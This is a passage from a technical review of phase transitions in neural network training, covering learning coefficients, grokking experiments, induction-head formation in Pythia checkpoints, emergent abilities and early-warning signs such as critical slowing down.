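with β = 1/log n. To see why this works, suppose that V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. The sampler then meets an excess loss of ε with a probability proportional to ε^(λ−1)e^(−nβε), and the average of that distribution is λ/(nβ). With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so an average excess loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72.

The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theorists know the exact values. For other networks there is usually no exact value to check against, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between similar models instead of relying on the absolute numbers. In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images, although the training loss fell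 to zero in most cases. All three changes also raise the effective temperature, so this result fits the idea that noise drives training toward degenerate regions.

The sampler needs careful tuning. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports experiments in which the step sizes that kept the sampler numerically stable differed by up to a factor of six. A change in the estimate during training is therefore informative only if the sampler's settings stay fixed.

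A more basic problem is that the definition assumes the checkpoint is at a local minimum. Cai and colleagues found directions of negative curvature throughout the pretraining of language models, so those checkpoints were not at minima. The sampler can drift downhill from such a point, and the estimate can even become negative. The estimate may still be useful, but the theorem about volumes no longer guarantees what it means.

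### Bayesian learning and training time

The main objection to using this theory for forecasts is that it doesn't include training time. The crossover formula describes how a Bayesian learner's probabilities change with the amount of data, while a training run moves one set of parameters step by step. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a sympathetic introduction to the theory, names the unclear link between Bayesian inference and gradient descent as its author's biggest source of doubt.

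In a typical grokking experiment, for example, the training set is fixed, so n never changes and the same solution has the lowest free energy throughout training. The formula therefore cannot explain the delay in generalization.

Language models partly get around this, because pretraining uses most of its data only once, so the number of examples seen grows with every step. But even if n stands for the number of tokens seen so far, the network may find a solution long after the free energy starts to favor it. Suppose an ability lowers the average loss by 0.01 and appears after a billion tokens. For the crossover to happen at that point, the new solution's coefficient would have to be about 480,000 higher than the old one's. If it is only 50 higher, the free energy favored the new solution from about 54,500 tokens onward, and the network took roughly 18,000 times as much data to find it. The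 soft-committee machines of Biehl and colleagues can get stuck in the same way.

Defenders of the theory also argue that gradient descent tends to find the solutions that a Bayesian learner would favor. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, acknowledge that this "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and they tested it by changing the training data. They trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two rules fit perfectly. One rule requires the brackets to be properly nested, and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. When two solutions have equal loss, the theory favors the one with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet calculated which training examples would raise one solution's coefficient relative to the other's, and changed the weight of those examples. After retraining, the share of networks that learned each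 rule shifted as predicted. In a language model with 3 million parameters, the same approach made induction heads form earlier or later.

These are real predictions, because Wang and Murfet calculated the change to the data before retraining. They predicted the direction of the resulting change, but not the step at which it would happen. Reweighting examples also changes the gradients directly, so the networks might have responded the same way even if gradient descent did not resemble Bayesian learning.

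A weaker defense is that any training method, Bayesian or not, moves over the same surface, so degenerate regions should shape its path. Lau and colleagues cite an earlier study of a toy model in which the loss fell and the coefficient rose in steps during training. On this view, the coefficient can serve as an order parameter, and researchers have used it as one on saved checkpoints of small language models. But without the Bayesian link, the theory gives no reason to expect the coefficient to change before an ability appears, so only experiments can show whether it does.

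## Controlled experiments on small networks

A researcher can train a small network hundreds of times, varying one suspected cause between runs, to see whether a sudden transition moves or disappears. If it does, the change caused the difference, at least in that network and on that task. Most experiments of this kind study grokking.

### Grokking in modular arithmetic

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues reported discovering the effect in small transformers trained on arithmetic with remainders. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 = 3, because counting restarts from zero at 97. The full addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The network trains on a random part of such a table and has to fill in the rest. Each number is represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 6 comes after 5.

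The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained a network with about 400,000 parameters on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network answered the training half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to become almost perfect.

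The improvement looks like a sudden jump after a long plateau because the published plot has a logarithmic time axis, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same width. On a linear axis, the plateau would fill only the first tenth of the run, and the climb could fill most of the rest. The improvement was delayed, but someone watching this run would have had plenty of time to see accuracy rising.

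The run was also an extreme case. Power and colleagues left out weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. When the training set held 25% to 30% of the entries in a table of permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the time to generalize five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training examples and on new ones rises at about the same time.

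### How much depends on chance

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters and counted how often it grokked across many seeds. In ten runs on addition modulo 10, the transition occurred between about epochs 320 and 760 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

Ootani then repeated runs with the same seed but a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. Changing the thread count changed whether the network grokked in 49 of 300 cases. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics chip changed the outcome in 19 of 100. The overall share of networks that grokked did not detectably change in either test. Near such a boundary, the outcome of a single run can depend on rounding, so a theory that starts from the training recipe can at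 best give the probability of a transition.

Ootani first suspected from single runs that the thread count and the graphics chip had systematic effects, and that one task was too hard for the model. Repeated runs refuted all three ideas. The model failed that task in all ten runs when trained on about 8% of the possible inputs, but learned it almost perfectly when trained on 40%.

Even when a network reliably groks, the time it takes varies. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports a spread of about 20% between seeds under identical settings. Many runs never grok. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) screened 1,000 runs, of which 177 reached 95% accuracy on new examples and only 105 had the long plateau and clean jump required for the main analysis. Selecting clean cases makes sense for studying a mechanism, but it excludes the runs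 needed to measure how often a prediction method raises false alarms.

### Weight decay and attention heads

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) gave an early explanation of grokking based on the overall size of the weights. They found that the loss on training examples stays low for all sufficiently large weights, while the loss on new examples is low only in an intermediate range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore memorize first and generalize later, once weight decay has shrunk the weights. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

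The same idea gives a rough estimate of the delay. With learning rate η and weight decay γ, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηγ in addition to the gradient update. After t steps without the gradient, the weights would shrink to about e^(−ηγt) of their original size. At η = 0.001, they would halve in about 690 steps if γ is 1 and 6,900 if γ is 0.1. The delay should therefore be roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay.

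Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, varied weight decay (γ) across 1,120 runs of transformers with 0.82 million to 85 million parameters. In the smallest model, raising γ twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2.0, cut the time to grok about thirteenfold, from 1,090 epochs to 83, which is close to the rough estimate. From 210 runs, Verma estimated the boundary between memorizing and grokking at γ ≈ 0.016, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.020. At γ = 10 the network collapsed, and all its attention heads (the parallel units that determine which tokens are combined) had identical patterns.

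Verma's value for this boundary is better understood as the weight decay that a particular network needs to grok within a particular training time than as a fixed threshold like a melting point. Power and colleagues' network grokked with no weight decay when they trained it for up to a million steps.

Verma also tracked how similar the attention heads' patterns were to one another. The average similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking. It later fell to 0.88 as the heads became more specialized, while accuracy held steady. This measurement and a related one together added about 3% to the running time.

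To test whether this coordination mattered, Verma trained 60 networks in three groups, leaving the first alone, resetting two of the eight heads to random values partway through training in the second, and clipping the weights in the third. Resetting the heads reduced their later specialization by 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect, while clipping had no significant effect. But every network with reset heads still grokked, with no change in final accuracy, so the experiment does not show that grokking depends on specialization.

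Verma then tried to use measurements at epoch 1,000 to predict whether a network would grok and keep its ability. On 50 new runs, the best method scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fell short of the 0.85 Verma had required in advance. The most informative input was the weight decay setting, which an engineer knows before training starts.

Grokking was sometimes temporary. Of 20 networks trained for 20,000 epochs, four failed to keep their accuracy on new examples. In one run that Verma examined closely, accuracy fell to 46%.

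### Indicators that appear without grokking

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for an early sign in the way neurons share information. Suppose two neurons carry independent random bits, and a third is on exactly when the other two differ. Any two of them look unrelated, but together they determine the third. This is synergy. If all three neurons carry the same bit, they are redundant instead. The measure in the paper, called O-information, is

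Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + Σⱼ [H(j) − H(all except j)]

where n is the number of neurons and H is entropy, the amount of information in bits. In the first example, each neuron has one bit of entropy, and any two or all three together have two, so Ω = 2 − 3 = −1. In the second, Ω = 1. Negative values indicate synergy.

Clauw and colleagues trained a network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, with five seeds per setting. To keep the calculation manageable, they sorted the neurons into ten groups and searched every combination of groups. Networks that later grokked had an early peak in synergy, while networks with extreme weight decay, which never grokked, had less synergy. The causal evidence was weaker. The most synergistic part of a network could learn the task when trained alone, but in the networks with the clearest early synergy, the remaining neurons did not perform very differently.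 Clauw and colleagues call these results preliminary.

A network crippled by extreme weight decay is easy to tell apart from one that will grok. A better test would use a network that memorizes the training data normally but never generalizes. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) produced such networks in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* by changing only which sums went into the training set.

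In the usual setup, a random half of the addition table is used for training. Since a + b = b + a, the training half contains about 75% of the pairs of numbers in at least one order. Tian and colleagues instead kept both orders of each pair, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, on the same side of the split. The training set was nearly the same size but covered only 50% of the pairs. With this split, the network did not grok in any of ten seeds.

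Three commonly cited indicators were still present, at least in part:

| Indicator | In the networks that did not grok |
|---|---|
| Sudden spikes in the training loss, known as Slingshots | Still appeared |
| Concentration of the weights on a few wave frequencies, which networks can use to do modular addition | Weaker, but still suggested some progress |
| A large enough training set | Practically the same size as in networks that grokked |

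Tian and colleagues then relaxed the pairing rule step by step. Grokking returned when coverage of the different sums rose from 65% to 68%. When they used ordinary random splits and varied the size of the training set, grokking appeared between 64% and 70%. These similar thresholds suggest that coverage matters more than the number of examples, at least for addition.

Tian and colleagues explain the delay geometrically. One region of parameter settings has low loss on the training half, and another has low loss on the validation half (the sums held back for testing). A network memorizes when it enters the first region and generalizes when it reaches the overlap. If the regions coincide, there is no delay between memorizing and generalizing. This explanation fits the results, but measuring the regions directly would take far too much computation, so the researchers relied on indirect tests.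 A simpler explanation, that the training data contained too little information, fits the paired-split results equally well. The paired split also makes the validation test harder, because none of the validation sums has its mirror image in the training half, whereas about half do with a random split.

Grokking also occurs in much simpler models. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which has no hidden features to learn, and induced it on arithmetic data by adding irrelevant inputs. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. An indicator designed around attention heads or wave frequencies could therefore miss delayed generalization that has another cause.

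Few experiments have used spin-glass theory to study grokking. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) tested whether the distribution of similarities between independently trained networks changed at the transition. The method failed its validity check, so the result is not evidence for or against such a change.

### Waiting times and learning coefficients

If grokking means crossing a barrier, the waiting time should follow the same exponential law as barrier crossing driven by thermal noise. Svante Arrhenius proposed this law for chemical reactions in 1889. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a version of it on 500 networks trained to add modulo 53. For the 168 that grokked, Lakkapragada used the loss and the local learning coefficient to estimate the free energy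 before and after the transition, then compared the difference in free energy with the logarithm of the time between memorizing and generalizing.

The fitted line sloped downward, which the paper counts as support, but the points were widely scattered around it. The paper's signs are also inconsistent, because its formula as written predicts an upward slope. A second experiment, on 60 very small networks with several transitions each, gave an upward slope, but a different method of detecting transitions gave a downward one. Lakkapragada judged this experiment inconclusive.

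A more basic problem is that the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier, while Lakkapragada measured the difference between the two ends. That difference doesn't determine the barrier's height, since two equally deep valleys can have a high ridge between them. Lakkapragada lists a way to estimate the barrier itself as future work. The experiment therefore leaves open whether grokking follows the Arrhenius law.

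The same paper compared estimated learning coefficients with theoretical values in models where the true values are known or nearly known. In a two-layer linear network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the theoretical coefficient for rank r (the number of independent patterns the network can pass through) is r(200 − r)/2. The curve fitted to the estimates had the right shape but was about 11% to 13% too low. At full rank it gave about 4,440 instead of 5,000.

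For polynomials of degree d, theory gives a coefficient of about d/2. The estimates were again too low, especially when the inputs covered a narrow range. One possible reason is that high powers of small numbers hardly affect the loss. At x = 0.5, x²⁰ is about one millionth, so an estimate based on limited data treats the coefficient of x²⁰ as if it made no difference. This is more likely than Lakkapragada's suggestion that a narrow range makes different polynomials equivalent, because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. The highest degrees, near 1,000, also had more coefficients than the 500 data points could determine.

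In a third set of models, which compress their input and then reconstruct it, the estimates rose almost perfectly in line with the number of independent directions in the data. Lakkapragada knew of no earlier result like it.

### Transitions that gradient descent does not make

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the transitions of a Bayesian learner with those of ordinary training in the same network. Superposition means storing more features than a network has dimensions. Here, the network squeezes six features into two dimensions and tries to recover them:

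f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a 2 × 6 matrix, so each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss has zero slope when the arrows point to the corners of certain regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the features with a loss of 0.0687, and a hexagon represents all six with a loss of 0.0482. The pentagon leaves the sixth feature's two weights and its bias free to vary, while the hexagon fixes all three. Each fixed parameter adds one half to the learning coefficient, which rises from 7 for the pentagon to 8.5 for the hexagon.

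The free-energy formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the Bayesian distribution, using ten datasets for each number of examples, and found the switch between 600 and 700. The prediction was close in this case, where they knew both solutions and could calculate their coefficients exactly.

They then trained the network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, and their experiments included 400 runs from varied starting points. The loss stayed on plateaus at the values calculated for the polygons, and the estimated learning coefficient generally rose as the loss fell. Some networks went from a square to a pentagon, but none were observed going from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though 1,000 examples is well past the Bayesian switch. A barrier may separate the two shapes, or the step may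 be very unlikely.

Chen and colleagues propose that every sudden change in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition, but that a Bayesian transition may have no corresponding change in training. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they observed and is inconclusive for two. If the proposal is right, Bayesian theory could help list the changes possible in a network, but not predict which will happen or when.

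### A small language model that made more kinds of error

Arithmetic tables and polygons are far from ordinary text. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They ran five seeds for 600 epochs and regularly generated 30,000 characters of text, counting a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

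Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. At about the same time, the number of different incorrect words reached a peak, then collapsed. The training loss showed no visible break. Hong and Hong interpret the temporary increase in incorrect words as a sign that the network was crossing a barrier, as in the first-order theory of grokking by Rubin and colleagues.

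The evidence for this interpretation is weak. Hong and Hong observed a change but did not vary any suspected cause, so they did not test an explanation for it. A simpler explanation for the peak is that a model has many more ways to misspell words once it begins to write longer ones. There are 26 one-letter strings and 17,576 three-letter ones.

One of Hong and Hong's main statistical measures also changes automatically with accuracy. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the count by its mean. A ratio near 1 is typical of rare, independent events, and they treat a lower ratio as a sign of hidden order. But if every word is independently correct with probability p, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 10% to 90%, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the ratio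 for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. This is the main pattern they report, and it requires no reorganization of the text. Independence alone does not explain the brief disturbance they saw during the transition.

### The same experiment at other sizes

A controlled experiment can establish a cause only in the network and task tested. A larger model may not change in the same way, and the few experiments that varied the network's size or design give reasons for caution about generalizing.

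At a weight decay of 1, Verma's 0.82-million-parameter model grokked reliably, but the 85-million-parameter model collapsed by epoch 3,000. The weight decay needed for grokking also depended on the type of network. It was about 0.014 for Mamba, a design that processes text without attention, and 0.051 for a plain fully connected network. Verma advises measuring the threshold again for each design.

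*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fitted one curve to memorization time and another to generalization time, each as a function of model size. The curves predicted that delayed generalization would disappear at every model size once the modulus exceeded about 168. At a modulus of 197, at least one run at each of 18 widths, from about 110,000 to 10 million parameters, generalized without a delay. But when the experiment was extended to ten seeds at one of those widths, eight still showed a delay.

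## Language models observed through their saved checkpoints

Few researchers can afford to train a large language model many times to see what shifts a transition, but they can measure models whose developers published checkpoints. Pythia, a widely used collection, has models in ten sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on about 300 billion tokens of English text. According to *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), each run has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, one at each power of two up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

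### The induction-head transition

The best-known sudden change in language models is the formation of induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training at the AI company Anthropic.

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. Two attention heads in different layers together predict "Dursley". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position information about the token just before it, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" preceded it. In a later layer, the induction head uses this information to attend from the new "Mrs" to "Dursley" and raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token. The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

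Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the benefit a model gets from earlier text, by how much lower its loss is on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, the difference was below 0.15 at first, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a small bump. None of this happened in one-layer models, which cannot chain two heads together. The change also caused new mistakes. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

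To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that an attention head could search by the previous token without help from another head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small, trained attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For the largest models, the evidence is only a correlation based on 15 points in training. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a more general change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

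Since the heads, the improvement and the bump appear at the same time, none of them gives advance warning of the others. Researchers have looked for earlier signs, with little success so far. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) examined 22 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models and found, in a preregistered test, that a head's weights did not reveal before the transition that it would become the previous-token head. The location of the heads also depends on chance. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three training runs from scratch produced induction heads in 12 different places, none of them shared between runs.

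The timing does not seem to depend on when special training data arrives either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the examples that contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in a 100-step window during the transition. This fits the solvable models, where steady growth during a plateau leads to a sudden drop in the loss. Barez and colleagues also describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behavior and only their combined effect was sharp.

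### Other transitions, early and late

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) looks for induction heads at ten checkpoints in each of three models with about a billion active parameters. About two-thirds of the heads in the final set were already recognizable after 0.3% to 2% of training. But the early and final sets shared only about a third of their combined members, because some early heads lost the function and other heads acquired it later. An auditor who identified the heads early and watched only those would miss much of the final mechanism.

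Xu also measured the variety in each head's output. In the induction heads sampled, this variety was elevated at or before the checkpoint where the head first qualified as an induction head. The public checkpoints are too sparse to show whether the variety rose before the head formed or at the same time. For one of the models, OLMoE, the earliest checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, when the heads had already formed.

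Other changes come much later in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted retrieval heads, which fetch specific information from earlier text, in the model OLMo-2. The count stayed at about 100 until roughly 2 trillion tokens, about halfway through the period studied, then rose to between 300 and 449. The average size of certain attention weights fell as the number of heads rose. The paper does not treat this fall as a precursor, because a single run cannot show which change leads the other.

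Song, Li and colleagues (2026) describe training as a phase transition in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. At each layer, they measure how distinct a document's internal representation is from those of other documents, and in how many directions its tokens vary. As text passes through the layers, these two quantities settle in the same small region in eight trained models, but drift away from it in most of 156 untrained networks. Across 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, the share of deep-layer measurements inside the region jumped from almost zero to a large majority between training steps 256 and 512.

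That jump ended by about 1.1 billion tokens, before induction heads usually form, so it could be a precursor to them. But steps 256 and 512 are neighboring checkpoints, so a gradual change between them would look the same as a jump. The untrained model at step 0 also happened to fall inside the region. Song and colleagues used fully trained models to draw the region's boundary. They followed only one training run at one model size, which is too little to establish a phase transition in the strict sense.

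### Stages in the learning coefficient

Unlike a search for induction heads, the local learning coefficient could in principle reveal a transition that nobody had thought to look for. It measures how many parameter directions the data constrain. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated it throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They smoothed the curve, used its plateaus to divide training into stages, and looked for changes in the model during each stage.

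| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change |

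Runs with other seeds produced similar stages, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. There was also an early sign of the induction circuit between steps 900 and 6,500, when the heads that would later form it began to pass information to one another. This happened before any measurable change in their attention patterns or the model's output. But Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit.

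The coefficient itself would have been hard to use as an alarm, because a plateau is recognizable only once the curve has started to move again. The coefficient also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the previous-token heads were developing, so an alarm set to respond only to increases would have missed this stage. In the theory's standard example of a transition, the coefficient rises as the loss falls, and Hoogland and colleagues say that explaining the decreases is an open problem. They also expect only large-scale changes to produce separate plateaus, so a narrow but dangerous skill might not show up in the curve.

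### A component-by-component test on Pythia-1B

The coefficient would be more useful if it showed which parts of a model were taking on a new function. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether it does, using all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B and the task of closing nested brackets in the right order. After "( [", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]". They divided the model into 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 fully connected blocks that follow attention). By disabling and restoring components, they identified 26 that carry out the task.

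They then compared two measurements for every component. A component's causal effect is the change in the model's predictions when the component's output is set to zero. Its Fisher trace measures curvature, or how strongly the predictions respond to small random changes in the component's weights. For small enough changes, the estimated learning coefficient is proportional to this curvature.

A component's curvature and causal effect tended to change together from one checkpoint to the next. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51 (1 is perfect agreement in rank and 0 is no relationship) after Ji and colleagues removed the influence of the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But the correlation was almost as high, 0.50, when they compared each component's curvature with the median causal effect across the whole model, and it was 0.26 when they used the causal effect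 of another component chosen at random. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a trend shared across the model, although 82% of components also showed some agreement of their own.

Monitoring this curvature could therefore show that a model is reorganizing, but it would not reliably show which component is changing. Another way to estimate the learning coefficient is to count the constrained directions instead of adding up their curvature. This count was more specific to individual components. But for the 26 components that carry out the task, changes in the count were almost unrelated to changes in causal effect, with a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.47 for the other components. Ji and colleagues explain that these 26 components grew stronger along directions the data had already constrained. An ability could therefore strengthen considerably without changing the count.

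Another problem is that the eight heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than the individual removals add up to. Changes in their summed curvature matched changes in the summed effects of removing them one at a time (0.71), but not changes in the effect of removing them together (0.03). Ji and colleagues also found that the usual sampling method for estimating the coefficient moves each weight by several times its typical size, which is far enough to change the model's predictions, so the estimate describes more than the checkpoint's immediate surroundings.

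All these measurements used artificial strings of brackets, so a monitor built this way needs test inputs for the ability it is meant to detect. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between the estimated coefficient and causal effect was 0.64 on the artificial strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Pythia-1B learns the task gradually and incompletely, so the experiment did not test a sudden transition. Comparing changes over the same interval also gives no advance warning.

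### Skills that appear at random times

Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more runs with new seeds for each of Pythia's five smaller sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The broad course of training was similar in all the runs. Accuracy on standard tests began to rise around step 1,000, about when induction heads form, regardless of size or seed. The runs agreed much less on individual answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, runs that differed only in seed scored about 0.5 for most of training.

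*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these 50 runs to find out when particular skills appear, including copying a sequence, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. It tests each skill with a single prompt and looks for the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token is correct.

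The probability of the right token typically stayed very low and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. The timing varied widely between seeds. Larger models learned to copy earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some smaller models never learned. A forecast based on one small run could therefore be wrong about when or whether a skill appears.

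To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint without the skill and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the next checkpoint, leaving all the weights unchanged. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier model could already do much of the necessary processing but was attending to the wrong tokens. Attention patterns are therefore a promising place to look for precursors. However, the test requires the later checkpoint, and the researchers selected the heads whose replacement helped most. Different prompts for the same copying task also became solvable at different times, and their sets of important heads only partly overlapped.

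They also trained small transformers on artificial tasks where they knew the correct attention pattern. In one, each symbol depended on three neighboring symbols in the previous row. With rows of 512 symbols, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention toward the right symbols, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, however long the rows were. As with parity targets, most of the delay came from finding the relevant inputs.

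### Real jumps and all-or-nothing metrics

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues described abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from how researchers score the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that measures such as exact match can jump while the underlying loss or token probability improves smoothly.

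Steady improvement in per-token accuracy can look like a sudden new ability when an answer counts only if every token is right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time gives a perfect answer about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token the figure is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%.

Wei and colleagues had already checked three text-generation tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two large multiple-choice exams. Performance began to improve noticeably only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value, whether they measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option or the squared error of the probabilities. Such a threshold could help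 with forecasting because scaling laws predict the loss well, but researchers first have to find it in a model that has already crossed it.

Baherwani and colleagues also point to the jump in the probability of the right token, which is a continuous measure. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probability can rise suddenly while its logarithm, the quantity that training improves, rises steadily. For example, if the logarithm rises steadily from −10 to 0, the probability stays below 5% for the first 70% of the way. The attention experiment is better evidence of a real internal change, though it does not show how quickly that change happened between the two checkpoints.

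Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, avoid this difficulty by using a loss. They trained networks to add and scored each by its highest loss on any single token when adding numbers longer than those in training. Across seeds, the scores still fell into clusters instead of spreading evenly between success and failure. The clusters show that runs can end in distinct states, but not how suddenly a run moves from one to another. They also suggest that chance differences between runs can create apparent jumps. If 30% of runs at one size and 90% at a larger size learn a skill, training one model of each size will produce a failure at the smaller size and a success at the larger one 63% of the time, even if the chance of success rises smoothly with size.

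The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis of two sets of public models, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. The analysis found no sharp transition on any of its twelve benchmarks. Individual skills could still change suddenly, because a benchmark average can hide such changes, just as the training loss can.

Both sides are partly right, and the choice of measure matters for early warning. An evaluator who tracks the log-probability of a correct answer may see progress long before the model gets anything right. But the evaluator must already have the question and its answer, which is unlikely for an ability nobody has thought of. Some harmful abilities are also all-or-nothing in practice. For example, a program that is 95% correct may not run.

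### Matching signals to known events

Nearly all these studies explain a change after it happened, and Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used the learning coefficient to predict a transition in advance.

The spacing of public checkpoints would also limit a more careful analysis. Howe's median lead time was 975 steps, so in most of a Pythia run, a warning and the event that follows it could both fall between two neighboring checkpoints.

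The number of runs is an even tighter limit. Pythia has ten runs at each of its five smaller sizes, but the original suite has only one per size. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds, but their checkpoints are not public. Even ten runs provide weak evidence about reliability. If a warning preceded the event in all ten, the true rate of missed events could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The runs at 410 million parameters cannot be used to estimate a false alarm rate for copying, because all ten models learned the skill. Two of these runs were also outliers, with spikes in the loss and unusual final accuracy.

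Researchers can reduce the advantage of hindsight by choosing a signal and a threshold on some seeds, then applying them unchanged to the other seeds, one checkpoint at a time. This would test whether a warning works on new runs of the same training recipe, but not whether it works for a larger model, a different dataset or an ability that was not used to choose the signal.

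## Forecasts made before the event and scored

Ecologists and climate scientists also try to predict sudden changes, and the warning sign they use most is critical slowing down. Before some transitions, a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. In principle, an engineer could look for slower recovery during training without knowing which ability was about to appear. Whether this slowdown occurs and can be detected depends on the type of transition and the amount of noise.

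### Slow recovery before a transition

Take an order parameter m with the free energy

F = r m²/2 + m⁴/4

and suppose that m moves downhill at a rate equal to the slope of F. While the control parameter r is positive, the lowest point is m = 0. The slope near it is about rm, so a small disturbance shrinks like e^(−rt) and the recovery time is 1/r. That is 1 at r = 1, 10 at r = 0.1 and 100 at r = 0.01, and it grows without limit as r falls to zero. Below zero, m grows continuously away from its old value, as in a magnet cooling through its critical temperature.

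Noise constantly disturbs the system, so an observer can see this without intervening. At temperature T, the variance of m is about T/r, so it grows a hundredfold as r falls from 1 to 0.01. Over the same range, the correlation between measurements one time unit apart rises from 0.37 to 0.99.

For a first-order transition, consider

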